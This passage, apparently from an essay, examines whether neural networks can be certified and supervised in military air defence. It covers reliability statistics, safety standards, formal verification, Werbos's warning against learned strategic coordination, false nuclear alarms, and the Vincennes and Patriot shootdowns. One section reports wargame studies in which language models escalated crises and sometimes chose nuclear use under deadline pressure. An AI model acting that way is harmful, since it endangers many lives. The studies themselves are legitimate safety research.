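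Civil aviation sets much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy would take some 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also examined methods that predict a program's reliability from the rate at which testers find its errors. For one experimental program, testers would have had to remove 23 errors, and the last alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

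An air defence does not obviously need to meet such a target. If it makes a few hundred engagement decisions in a war, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might be better than its crews could manage. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could measure even very high reliability in a system that seldom receives an input and runs quickly in tests. The arithmetic therefore does not rule out certifying a network for air defence, but testers lack trials that anyone has reason to think resemble the next war.

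Specialists differ about how far the statistical approach can go. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, showed that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require a number, and Ashmore warned that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

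### What standards and assessors said

In Britain, Defence Standard 00-55 of 1996 set the rules for safety-related software in military equipment. It required a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, supported by objective evidence, that the software is safe enough for its purpose. The evidence had to include analysis of the software as well as tests. Developers of a neural network could produce test results easily enough, but little analysis.

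IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four levels. For a function that acts only on demand, the highest level requires fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The standard's part on software marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at every level except the lowest, but this applies only to its use for correcting faults, and developers can depart from the advice if they give reasons. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the standard sets a reliability target for the safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that target. It recommends development methods instead. Many of these help by making people write down and review what a program should do, so they don't help with a network's weights.

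Lloyd's Register wanted assessment methods that would supply the missing confidence. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Paven, 1996), the thesis that began the project with Aston, explained that the usual methods no longer covered every aspect of safety. It also openly stated the commercial motive, which was that the first company able to assess safety-related networks would have an advantage over its competitors. However, a serious failure in a system the company had certified could damage its reputation and make it liable.

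The project produced guidelines and tried them on two applications. One was a commercial instrument that tracks sleep from the electrical activity of the brain. It analysed a night's recording in ten seconds, a task that took about an hour by hand. Its developers had checked it against 7,200 expert-scored samples, but they had set performance targets only at the end of the project. The instrument also tended to classify unfamiliar signals as wakefulness, without alerting the user that they were unfamiliar. Johnson and colleagues had warned of the same defect in 1990.

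The other application was a prototype for controlling a car engine, in which a network would replace tables that engineers had filled in by experiment. Its developers, too, had left the performance requirements incomplete, and they had not tested their assumption about the noise in the data.

Nabney and colleagues were still hopeful. They thought the lapses came from the youth of the technology and were common in ordinary software too. If developers worked methodically and tested properly, they thought, assessors should be able to validate a network about as effectively as a conventional program. Their project is good evidence against the view that nobody can assess a network, but weaker evidence about weapons, because clinicians used the sleep monitor as an aid to diagnosis and had plenty of sleeping patients to test it on. The project also excluded networks that control a system directly,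 because training them is different and raises questions of stability.

Engineers who had to advise clients were less hopeful. In the autumn of 2000, Ken Frith asked a safety mailing list at the University of York how anyone could give satisfactory assurance for something that changes itself as it learns. The usual advice to clients who wanted such systems in safety-critical functions had been not to use them, Frith wrote, but customers were increasingly unwilling to accept it. Harper collected the suggestions that followed into a sequence:

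1. Redesign the system without the AI component.
2. If the customer refuses, isolate that component behind conventional ones that can block a dangerous action.
3. If that is impossible, withdraw from the project.

Ladkin, who took part in the discussion, thought professional codes obliged engineers to tell a customer when the state of the art could not deliver what the customer wanted. It covered intelligent systems in general, with automated roads as the main example. Harper was advising people building systems at that time, and expected research to produce better answers over ten years or more.

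A few years later, Kurd and Kelly described the practical outcome in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*. Medicine, industry and defence all used neural networks in safety-related work, but typically only in an advisory role, because nobody had produced a convincing argument that they were safe enough to do more. Whether this restriction protects anyone depends on the people who receive the advice, but it does show that certification had an effect, since developers could not give the networks authority to act without such an argument.

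### Designs that need less trust

Kurd and Kelly proposed four requirements for a network that was to do more than advise:

- It has learned the intended function, or a part of it that is safe to use alone.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that new learning does not erase old.
- It copes with faulty inputs.
- It never produces a hazardous output.

Designers could make these requirements easier to argue for by letting the network learn during development but not in service, building it from modules whose functions can each be described, or adding a monitor that checks its outputs. Each measure has a drawback. For example, a network that cannot learn in service will not adapt to a new enemy tactic until somebody retrains it and repeats the tests. Kurd and Kelly acknowledged that too many constraints could remove the advantages that justified using a network.

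Monitors and isolation work best where designers know of a safe fallback. A railway signal can turn red and an industrial plant can shut down, but air defence has no equivalent. Holding fire when a monitor rejects a "hostile" label is safe if the object is an airliner but could be disastrous if it is a missile. A monitor can still enforce a decision people made beforehand about which mistake they would rather risk. It could also measure how far an input lies from the training data, as Nabney and colleagues recommended for safety-critical networks, and refer unfamiliar objects to a person, but in a real attack many objects may be unfamiliar at once.

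NASA carried this kind of engineering furthest. Its Intelligent Flight Control System used neural networks to help an aircraft keep flying after damage such as a jammed rudder, and NASA flew versions of it on a modified F-15 fighter. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) set out how to check the system. It used one kind of network that learned the aircraft's aerodynamics before the flight and then stayed fixed, and another that kept learning in the air.

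Engineers were to train the fixed network until it reached the smallest error with the fewest weights, freeze the weights, and confirm that loading them into the aircraft had not altered them. They would then compare its outputs with known values on separate test data and record the largest and average errors. They would also check for unexpected jumps in its behaviour between the training points, which would have exposed the hole in Armstrong's example. Further tests would cover its sensitivity to small changes in the inputs, its response to failures elsewhere in the aircraft, and its performance with a pilot at the controls.

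This programme was possible because the fixed network estimated physical quantities for which NASA had wind-tunnel data and known valid ranges, which together came close to a specification. An air force cannot measure an enemy's future behaviour in this way. For the network that learned in flight, Mackall and colleagues offered no complete method and reported that research was still under way.

### Proofs about networks

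Researchers have since learned to prove some statements about a network for every input in a given range, without running separate tests. The small network shows how. Take all aircraft with a speed of at least 0.8, a height of at most 0.2 and an echo of at most 0.3. With the weights it had after one training step, a verifier works through it like this:

1. Unit A responds positively to speed and negatively to height and echo, so its lowest output comes from the slowest, highest aircraft with the largest echo. Across the whole range, its output lies between 0.756 and 0.884.
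2. Unit B has the opposite signs, and its output lies between 0.261 and 0.465.
3. The final output rises with A and falls with B. It therefore lies between 0.613 and 0.688.

Every aircraft in the range scores above 0.5, so the network labels all of them attack aircraft. A few lines of arithmetic cover the infinitely many possible inputs in the range. In larger networks the limits become looser with each layer, so a verifier has to split the range into many small pieces or use more elaborate mathematics.

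In 2017 Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used a verification program called Reluplex to check 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, trained to advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved, for instance, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Some proofs took hours. Researchers have since extended such methods to much larger networks, and yearly competitions compare verification programs.

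A proof of this kind rules out wild outputs for inputs between those tested, the possibility Armstrong complained about in 1992, but it does not supply the missing specification of what the right output is. In the collision example, engineers knew the right advice. In the small network, the proof shows that everything in the range is labelled "attack aircraft", but not that everything in the range is an attack aircraft.

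Many researchers avoid this problem by proving only that a label stays the same when the input changes slightly, which protects against some of an enemy's tricks. A wrong label can also pass this check. The small network mistook the climbing airliner, with inputs of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7, for an attack aircraft. If each input varies by up to 0.01, the score never falls below 0.528, so the network keeps giving the same wrong label.

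Regulators have moved in the direction that Kurd and Kelly suggested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers networks that assist people or work alongside them, with weights frozen at approval. It leaves more independent systems, and those that learn in service, for later. In November 2025 the agency proposed a first set of formal specifications along these lines.

Military rules are harder to meet. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests to show that a system will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, and new tests after the system changes. The British defence ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI likewise require evidence of safety throughout a system's life. To test against a realistic enemy, armed forces still depend on exercises, simulations, and recordings from wars fought by others.

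## Why a learning system that coordinates a whole defence was thought too hazardous

Paul Werbos, who had set out the mathematics of backpropagation in a 1974 thesis, wanted NASA to do much more with neural networks in flight control. He had also managed research funding at the National Science Foundation and been president of the International Neural Network Society in 1991 and 1992. In *Neural Networks for Flight Control*, a paper for a NASA workshop in August 1994, he named missile interception as a promising use of the technology. But he advised against using it for "global coordination in strategic defense", which he called too hazardous "in an application where computers might order attacks on human beings".

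Armstrong and the certifiers had worried about neural networks in general, but Werbos was writing about a learning system in charge of a missile defence. He had no general objection to networks or to weapons.

Guiding an interceptor means steering one missile towards a target that somebody has already chosen. The task lasts seconds or minutes, and engineers can measure success by how closely the interceptor passes its target. Coordinating a defence means deciding, across all sensors and batteries at once, which targets to engage, which weapons to use and which to hold back for later. Engineers can apply the same family of methods to both tasks.

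### Learning to look ahead

Approximate dynamic programming is a family of methods for making decisions whose effects build up over time. Werbos (1998), in *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, illustrated such decisions with a fisherman who has to meet a quota. Each month the fisherman makes the best decision for that month, which after a bad one means fishing the lake harder to catch up. That leaves fewer fish to breed, so the next month takes still more effort, and eventually the stock dies out.

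Dynamic programming avoids this by giving each situation, or state, a long-run value J, as Bertsekas's team did for interceptor allocation. With benefits in place of losses, the Bellman equation behind their method reads:

J(s) = maxₐ { U(s, a) + E[J(s′)] / (1 + r) }

Here s is the present state, a is an action, U is the immediate benefit, s′ is the state that follows, E is the expected value, and r is a discount rate for later benefits. The value of a state is the highest expected total of immediate and discounted later benefits that any action can bring.

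Suppose a site has two interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying a missile. One missile is heading for a depot worth 4. There is a 60 per cent chance that a second will follow, aimed at a town worth 10. The calculation starts from the last step. With two interceptors left, the expected benefit there is 0.6 × 10 × 0.91 = 5.46. With one left it is 0.6 × 10 × 0.7 = 4.2. Leaving r at zero, the first decision looks like this:

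| Interceptors fired now | Benefit now | Expected benefit later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.46 | 5.46 |
| One | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Two | 3.64 | 0 | 3.64 |

Firing one interceptor at the first missile is nearly twice as good as firing both, which is what a commander who thought only about that missile would do. Firing both would be best if the forecast chance of a second missile were below 12 per cent.

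Bertsekas's team used a single network to estimate J in larger battles, but the designs that Werbos favoured have three. A critic network estimates J, a model network predicts the next state, and an action network selects an action. Suppose the critic's estimate for the opening state above is 5, but firing one interceptor brings 2.8 immediately and leads to a state with a value of 4.2. The total is 7, so the estimate is 2 too low and training raises it. Backpropagation from the critic through the model to the action network then finds which change in the action would increase the predicted value.

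### An argument in four steps

Werbos gave the objection a single paragraph. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. A well-designed controller of the ordinary kind can be kept stable.
2. Coordinating a defence requires planning, and planning requires changes to the design that make the system more autonomous.
3. These changes make its behaviour less predictable and weaken the reasons for expecting it to be stable.
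4. Such a system might order attacks on people, so the hazard is too great.

A controller is stable if a small disturbance produces a limited response that dies away. For ordinary designs, Werbos relied on limits to how sharply a network's output can change with its input, like the one Armstrong derived from bounded weights. The workshop also supplied some evidence. In a difficult simulated aircraft landing, conventional controllers and a learning system without a model network failed every time, while a system with all three parts succeeded in 80 per cent of runs. S. Balakrishnan reported success in simulated missile interception, using a simple formula as the critic instead of a neural network. In a 1995 paper, Werbos wrote that Balakrishnan's controller came at least ten times closer to the ideal path than competing methods.

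These results show that the designs outperformed the alternatives in simulation, but not that they were safe. Werbos's later work also weakened the claim about stability. In 1998 he found that none of the established ways of training a critic was guaranteed to converge, even when the controlled system was simple and free of noise. Some variants did converge, but with noise they almost always learned the wrong values. Werbos proposed new methods meant to fix this. His analysis concerned critics that learn while in use, so engineers could avoid part of the problem by training a controller beforehand and freezing it, provided the training had reached a good solution.

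For the changes that planning requires, the 1994 paper referred readers to Werbos's *Supervised Learning*, which recommended networks that feed their output back into themselves until it stops changing. Such a network can learn, for example, whether all the parts of a drawing are connected, which an ordinary feedforward network cannot. *Supervised Learning* doesn't mention any hazard, but its example supports the argument. Erasing one dot can break a connection and reverse the right answer, so a network that does this job well must sometimes change its output sharply in response to a small change in its input.

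Later papers described the planner in more detail. *A 3-Brain Architecture for Brain-Like Intelligence* says that each full round of updates extends an ordinary critic's horizon by only one period. If a defence makes a decision every second, its critic would need 3,600 rounds to reach an hour ahead, while a method that doubles the horizon each round would need 12. Werbos's *Brain-Like Intelligent Control* divided the planner into "decision blocks", each of which selects one of the blocks below it. Some of the networks inside are deliberately random, so that the system can generate possibilities and try new things.

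These features do make behaviour harder to predict. If one block defends the capital and another defends the missile fields, a slight difference in a radar reading could redirect every battery in the country. With random networks, two identical attacks could meet different defences. The output of hand-written rules can also change abruptly, since a single point could change the label Patriot gave an aircraft. But an officer could look up Patriot's thresholds, and crossing one affected only a single aircraft.

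The last step has the least support. Werbos offered it as a personal view, with no simulation, accident record or proof. Nor did he explain in the paper how a shield against missiles, which have no crews, would come to attack people. It might if it also controlled weapons against crewed aircraft, or if its plans included strikes on launch sites. *Brain-Like Intelligent Control* lists "entire factories or battlefields" among the things such a planner might manage, and does not repeat the warning. The objection is therefore an expert's judgement, which carries some weight because Werbos was asking for money for the technology at the time and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its dangers.

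### Three false alarms

Missile warning systems have come close to the situation Werbos feared, in which a machine reports an attack that is not happening. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, described three American cases. They involved ordinary computers that supplied warnings to commanders of nuclear forces. None involved neural networks or a missile defence. The important questions here are how people discovered each mistake and whether a learned coordinator could have done the same.

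On 5 October 1960, the warning system at NORAD, the North American air defence command, reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. A radar at Thule in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system. According to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, Thompson's essay on expert systems and nuclear weapons, the Canadian air marshal in command ordered a check, which took 15 to 20 minutes to show that the warning was false. By Borning's figures, a Soviet missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States and radar could detect it about halfway through its flight, so the check took as long as real missiles would have needed to arrive after detection.

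A network could easily learn to ignore the moon from recordings of moonrises, but one trained before the radar had recorded any would have had no examples to learn from, and might have reported an attack with as much confidence as the software did. The air marshal was able to doubt the report without having seen a moonrise on radar before.

On 9 November 1979, somebody fed a test tape of a simulated attack into a NORAD computer that was mistakenly connected to the live warning system. The alert lasted six minutes, and ten fighters took off. Borning credits human judgement, and procedures that allowed time for it, with preventing such alerts from escalating. NORAD's procedures also required confirmation from an independent system, such as the radars that track missiles in flight.

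This is the hardest of the three cases for a learned coordinator. Its designers would have had no real nuclear attacks to train it on, so they would have had to use simulated ones, perhaps including that tape, and the false attack would have matched what the system had learned to recognise. It could have caught the mistake only if it received the radar data separately and had been trained or programmed to treat an attack as suspect when the radars did not detect it.

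A failed computer chip set off the false alarm of 3 June 1980. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same form as attack warnings, with a zero for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced the zero with random digits. At 1.26 in the morning, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. About 100 B-52 crews received orders to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii.

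Officers at three command posts conferred and doubted that the attack was real because NORAD itself saw no attack, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts had different information. They cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. A machine could have made those comparisons faster without needing to learn. An ordinary error-detecting code, which the messages lacked, would probably have exposed the corrupted numbers before anyone saw them.

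Borning did not think the United States had been close to launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. Firing interceptors at a false alarm would also do less direct harm than a mistaken nuclear strike, since it might only waste the interceptors. The danger grows if other forces act on the same warning, or if the enemy sees the interceptor launches and misreads them.

### When two defences react to each other

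After the 1980 alarm, some people feared that Soviet forces might have seen the American preparations and begun their own. The Pentagon detected no rise in Soviet readiness, but its officials would not rule out that another false alert could set off a chain reaction. Borning treated the two countries' forces as one interacting system that human checks kept stable in calm times. In a crisis, officers would be less willing to dismiss a warning as a computer error, and each side would react more strongly to the other.

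A simple model shows how two defences could escalate a false alarm by reacting to each other. Suppose that each side answers any new rise in the other's alert level with a rise k times as large. If k is 0.8, a false alarm of size 1 leads to responses of 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and the tenth is only 0.11. If k is 1.2, the tenth response is 6.2 and the responses are still growing. Testing one defence against a recorded enemy would not reveal this difference, because the recorded enemy does not react to what the defence does.

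Learning makes this harder to control because the model network forecasts an opponent's behaviour from the past, and an opponent that is also learning will change its behaviour in response. Each side's critic would then value actions against an enemy that no longer behaves as predicted. A proof that each system is stable in fixed surroundings would not cover the two together.

Unrelated events can add to the pressure. On one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. An American general reportedly feared the reports would trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's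 president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

Combining such reports by computer was already a goal in the 1980s. Suppose a system starts from a 1 in 10,000 chance that war has begun, and each report is five times as likely in war as in peace. If it treats the four reports as independent, it multiplies the odds by 625 and puts the chance of war at about 6 per cent. But if a tense week makes everyone misread harmless events, the reports are not independent and the true figure is much lower. A network could learn this only from examples of such weeks, which are rare.

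### If there is no time to consult anyone

Supporters of automation can reply that a defence that waits for people to decide may fail completely. Thompson, who opposed automatic decisions, reported the argument that only computers could judge an attack in the time available. In Europe, missiles could reach their targets in eight minutes. Thompson answered that no designer could foresee every future "moonrise", so no computer could be infallible. That is true, but a fallible defence may still be better than one that is too slow to work.

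Werbos reasoned this way about damaged aircraft. If an aircraft has lost part of a wing, a controller that saves it half the time is a great improvement, and formal proofs of stability matter less. The comparison is weaker for a national defence because the aircraft controller takes over only when disaster is already likely. A coordinator would run every day, and on nearly all of those days the right decision would be to do nothing. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a mistaken engagement on any given day, the chance of at least one mistaken engagement over ten years would be about 31 per cent.

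If a government kept the coordinator switched off until a crisis, it would be activating a doubtful system when caution mattered most. Borning raised this objection to a similar proposal for launching nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. The coordinator would also be operating in conditions that nobody had been able to rehearse, which was Parnas's complaint about programmed missile defence.

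The need for speed also does not by itself justify a learning system. Patriot's hand-written software could already coordinate a battery within seconds, and the Eastport group had proposed small groups of weapons that would need little coordination from above. A learned planner would be justified only if it saved substantially more lives than those alternatives, and to be convinced of that, Werbos's critics would need evidence from something more realistic than a small simulated battle.

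### Learned planners and simulated crises today

Research continues on both uses that Werbos distinguished. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) deals with steering an interceptor, the use he welcomed. (Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is now the usual name for this family of methods.) *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026), which is about allocation, returns to the shoot-look-shoot defence that Hosein and Athans studied and examines how the preferred rule changes with the defence's objective.

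The line between guidance and coordination is becoming less clear. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* points out that the choice of target and the interceptor's path affect each other, and that planning them separately can give worse results. Recent methods therefore optimise the two together. An engineer who accepted learning for guidance but refused it for coordination would have to decide which of the two such a system counts as.

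Evidence about escalation comes from large language models, which differ greatly from the controllers Werbos discussed. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three of them play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. None chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The game also included random accidents that replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told this was unintended.

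Time pressure had a large effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. One model seemed passive in open-ended crises but would use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. Unhurried exercises might therefore give a false picture of how a planner would act in a battle lasting minutes. However, the models were playing roles in a fictional contest, and one of the two states had a leader described as tolerant of risk.

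*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 76 escalation scenarios to eight models, with different countries in the deciding role. Threats or use of nuclear weapons made up 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Most were threats, and actual use made up no more than 1.9 per cent of any model's answers. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions.

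Some of that inconsistency arose because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets answers vary. But Werbos worried about this kind of unpredictability, and a planner with random networks would have it by design. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show whether the models chose worse than officials would have, but Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

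Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models may still influence those decisions through the assessments and options they give decision-makers.

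## Whether a human supervisor could catch the errors

Supporters of automated defence usually answered these objections by saying that if a network misread an aircraft or a planner chose something reckless, a person would have to approve the shot, or could stop it. In the 1980s, Congress insisted that every design for strategic defence keep a "man in the loop".

To catch the machine's errors, a human supervisor needs time to think, enough knowledge of the machine to question it, and the authority to overrule it. The supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the machine's own conclusion, because someone who sees only the word "hostile" can do little but agree. A crew with two minutes, an altitude reading and a flight schedule might notice that the small network had mistaken a climbing airliner for an attack aircraft, but a crew with five seconds and a symbol on a screen probably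 would not.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was firing at Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airport served both civil and military aircraft, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. About seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

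The ship's Aegis system had recorded data that investigators could compare with what the crew believed. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets out the sequence of events. Times are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance | Data in the Aegis system | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|---|
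| 06:47 | 47 | Civil transponder code | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots, civil code only | An operator reports a military code, and the label "F-14" goes up on a large display |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | The ship tells its superiors it will fire at 20 miles; one officer calls out "possible" commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire |
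| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Reports of falling altitude begin soon afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet, 385 knots, climbing | The ship fires; several operators later remember 7,000 to 8,000 feet |

The F-14 label probably came from an awkward piece of equipment. An operator read transponder codes on a separate device, which picked up signals only from a limited range of distances that had to be adjusted by hand. The operator left that range set over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered with a military code, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner's track.

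The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the petty officer who made them had a console that showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously bends new information to fit what he already expects. The investigators also thought he might have confused distance with altitude. The captain's air warfare adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but passed the report on without checking, and testified that he "had no reason to doubt them".

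Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, follow later accounts that blame a change of track number. Aegis had automatically replaced the airliner's number, 4474, with 4131, and 4474 had passed to an American naval aircraft. The Navy's timeline gives this explanation some support. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was flying at about 385. The similar speeds could be a coincidence, and a mix-up of track numbers would not account for every report of a descent.

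The captain, Will Rogers, had the authority to refuse to fire. He held fire once, when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. But he had only about three minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. The large display in front of him could not show changes in altitude. Information aboard the ship that might have saved the airliner did not reach him.

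Another American ship, the frigate *Sides*, was about 18 miles away. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and partly because he thought F-14s could do little against ships. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a regular passenger flight. Supervision worked better on the *Sides*, though the ship was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not heading towards it.

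The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that correct data would have changed the outcome, because an attacker could also use a civil code and an air corridor. Crowe's reasoning implies that if no available evidence could have cleared the airliner in time, a supervisor could not have protected it, however well the displays worked.

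### What the computer had decided

In July 1988, before the Navy published its findings, the physicist Peter Zimmerman offered a different explanation in a newspaper article, *Man in Loop Can Only Be as Flawless as Computers*. He wrote that the ship's artificial intelligence programs had classified the Airbus as probably hostile and reported this to the captain, who simply accepted it. Zimmerman directed his argument at the Strategic Defense Initiative, where he thought the supervisor would also see only a screen and be "captive to the computer", with no independent information to second-guess it.

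The investigation contradicts this account of the *Vincennes*. The crew identified the aircraft as an F-14 and reported that it was descending, while the ship's computers recorded a civil transponder code and a steady climb. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The public had also heard the crew's version before learning what the computers had recorded. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first described the airliner as diving and outside its normal air corridor.

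Zimmerman's general point holds despite the factual mistake. Rogers did depend on conclusions reached by his crew, rather than his computer, and had little chance to examine the evidence behind them. If an air defence system left identification to a neural network, the supervisor would depend on the network in the same way, and could not ask it to look again.

The Flight 655 case shows that trained people can turn correct data into a wrong decision within a few minutes. It cannot show whether a neural network would have identified the aircraft correctly, because Aegis ran hand-written software that nobody had trained to tell airliners from fighters. A network that received the altitude, speed and code might have given the right answer, or might have learned that aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas during a gun battle are usually hostile. A crew already convinced it faced an F-14 might have overruled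 a network that classified the aircraft as an airliner, and would have had even less reason to check the altitude if the network had classified it as an attack aircraft.

The Navy tried to remove some of the causes. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large displays and making the code reader's window follow the selected aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also promised psychological testing for Aegis operators. Better displays help a supervisor use the available information, but they don't give the supervisor more time.

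### Trusting a machine too much

The *Vincennes* crew made too little use of a machine that was right. Psychologists have paid more attention to the opposite mistake, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to miss a problem the machine didn't report, or to act on a false report.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured both. Students did a simplified flight task that required them to watch gauges and respond to events. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

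When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students working without an aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. If an air defence crew accepted false "hostile" labels at that rate, it would stop only about one mistaken shot in three. However, students in a laboratory have little to lose, and nobody has shown that trained crews would accept false labels as often.

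Professional experience does not remove the problem, however. In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine instruments showed normal readings. Pilots shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared, a memory error much like that of the *Vincennes* crew.

A more accurate network could make its supervisors worse at catching errors. Suppose it mislabels one aircraft in 10,000 and a crew watches 50 a day. The network will make a mistake about once every 200 days, and by then the crew may have stopped expecting any. Inserting false labels in the crew's training exercises would give them practice, but only with the kinds of mistake the instructors had thought of.

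Military researchers were discussing trust of this kind by the mid-1990s. *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995) collects the papers of a workshop that the British and American air forces supported in Cambridge in September 1994. The organisers asked whether there were decisions that a pilot and an "electronic crewmember" should never be trusted to make together, and what checks should be placed on the pair. The workshop was about aircraft cockpits, not air defence, and covered several kinds of intelligent software.

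Aircrew at the workshop did not want to become "tag along button pushers". They accepted such a machine on condition that they stayed in charge and that it never surprised them. Neural networks would have struggled to meet the second condition. The participants nevertheless expected crews to need some automated help with decisions, because missions were growing more complex and crews smaller. Group Captain G. A. Miller of the British defence ministry warned that industry would soon offer, or already offered, systems that aircrew could not fully exploit.

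### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, human operators supervised Patriot batteries that could fire by themselves. Late on 22 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot battery's radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at it. Bode and Watts count 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign, so the two shootdowns were 18 per cent of the total.

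Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that the failure of the Tornado's electronic identification equipment had contributed. The board of inquiry also cited Patriot's broad criteria for such missiles, the crew's training, and the fact that the battery was operating alone. Designers cannot fix this kind of error simply by narrowing the criteria, because the system would then miss a missile flying a little slower or at an unusual angle.

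According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision to fire at the Tornado. The lieutenant had authority to refuse but very little independent information, since the screen showed a missile and the aircraft did not answer the electronic challenge. If the screen was right, the missile was about to hit the battery.

Patriot units also used an automatic mode, in which the crew did even less. Once an operator had set the launchers to "ready", the system could fire without further human action. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre writes that the F-18 was lost after a commander readied the launchers against what looked like a ballistic missile and they fired. The commander's order was in effect the decision to engage, although it sounded like a preparation.

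The US Army's confidence in automation had made matters worse. After the Gulf War of 1991, when officials exaggerated Patriot's success against Iraqi missiles, the Army cut crew training and assigned less experienced people to the system. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory who worked on Patriot for many years, argued that automatic operation required more expertise, because the crew's remaining task was to recognise when the machine was wrong.

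The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, similarly found that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The Tornado case suggests that a larger role would not have been enough without better information. Patriot's classifier used criteria written by people, and its weakness in labelling tracks was known before the war. A crew supervising a neural network might not even know which kinds of aircraft it was likely to mislabel.

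### Twenty-eight systems

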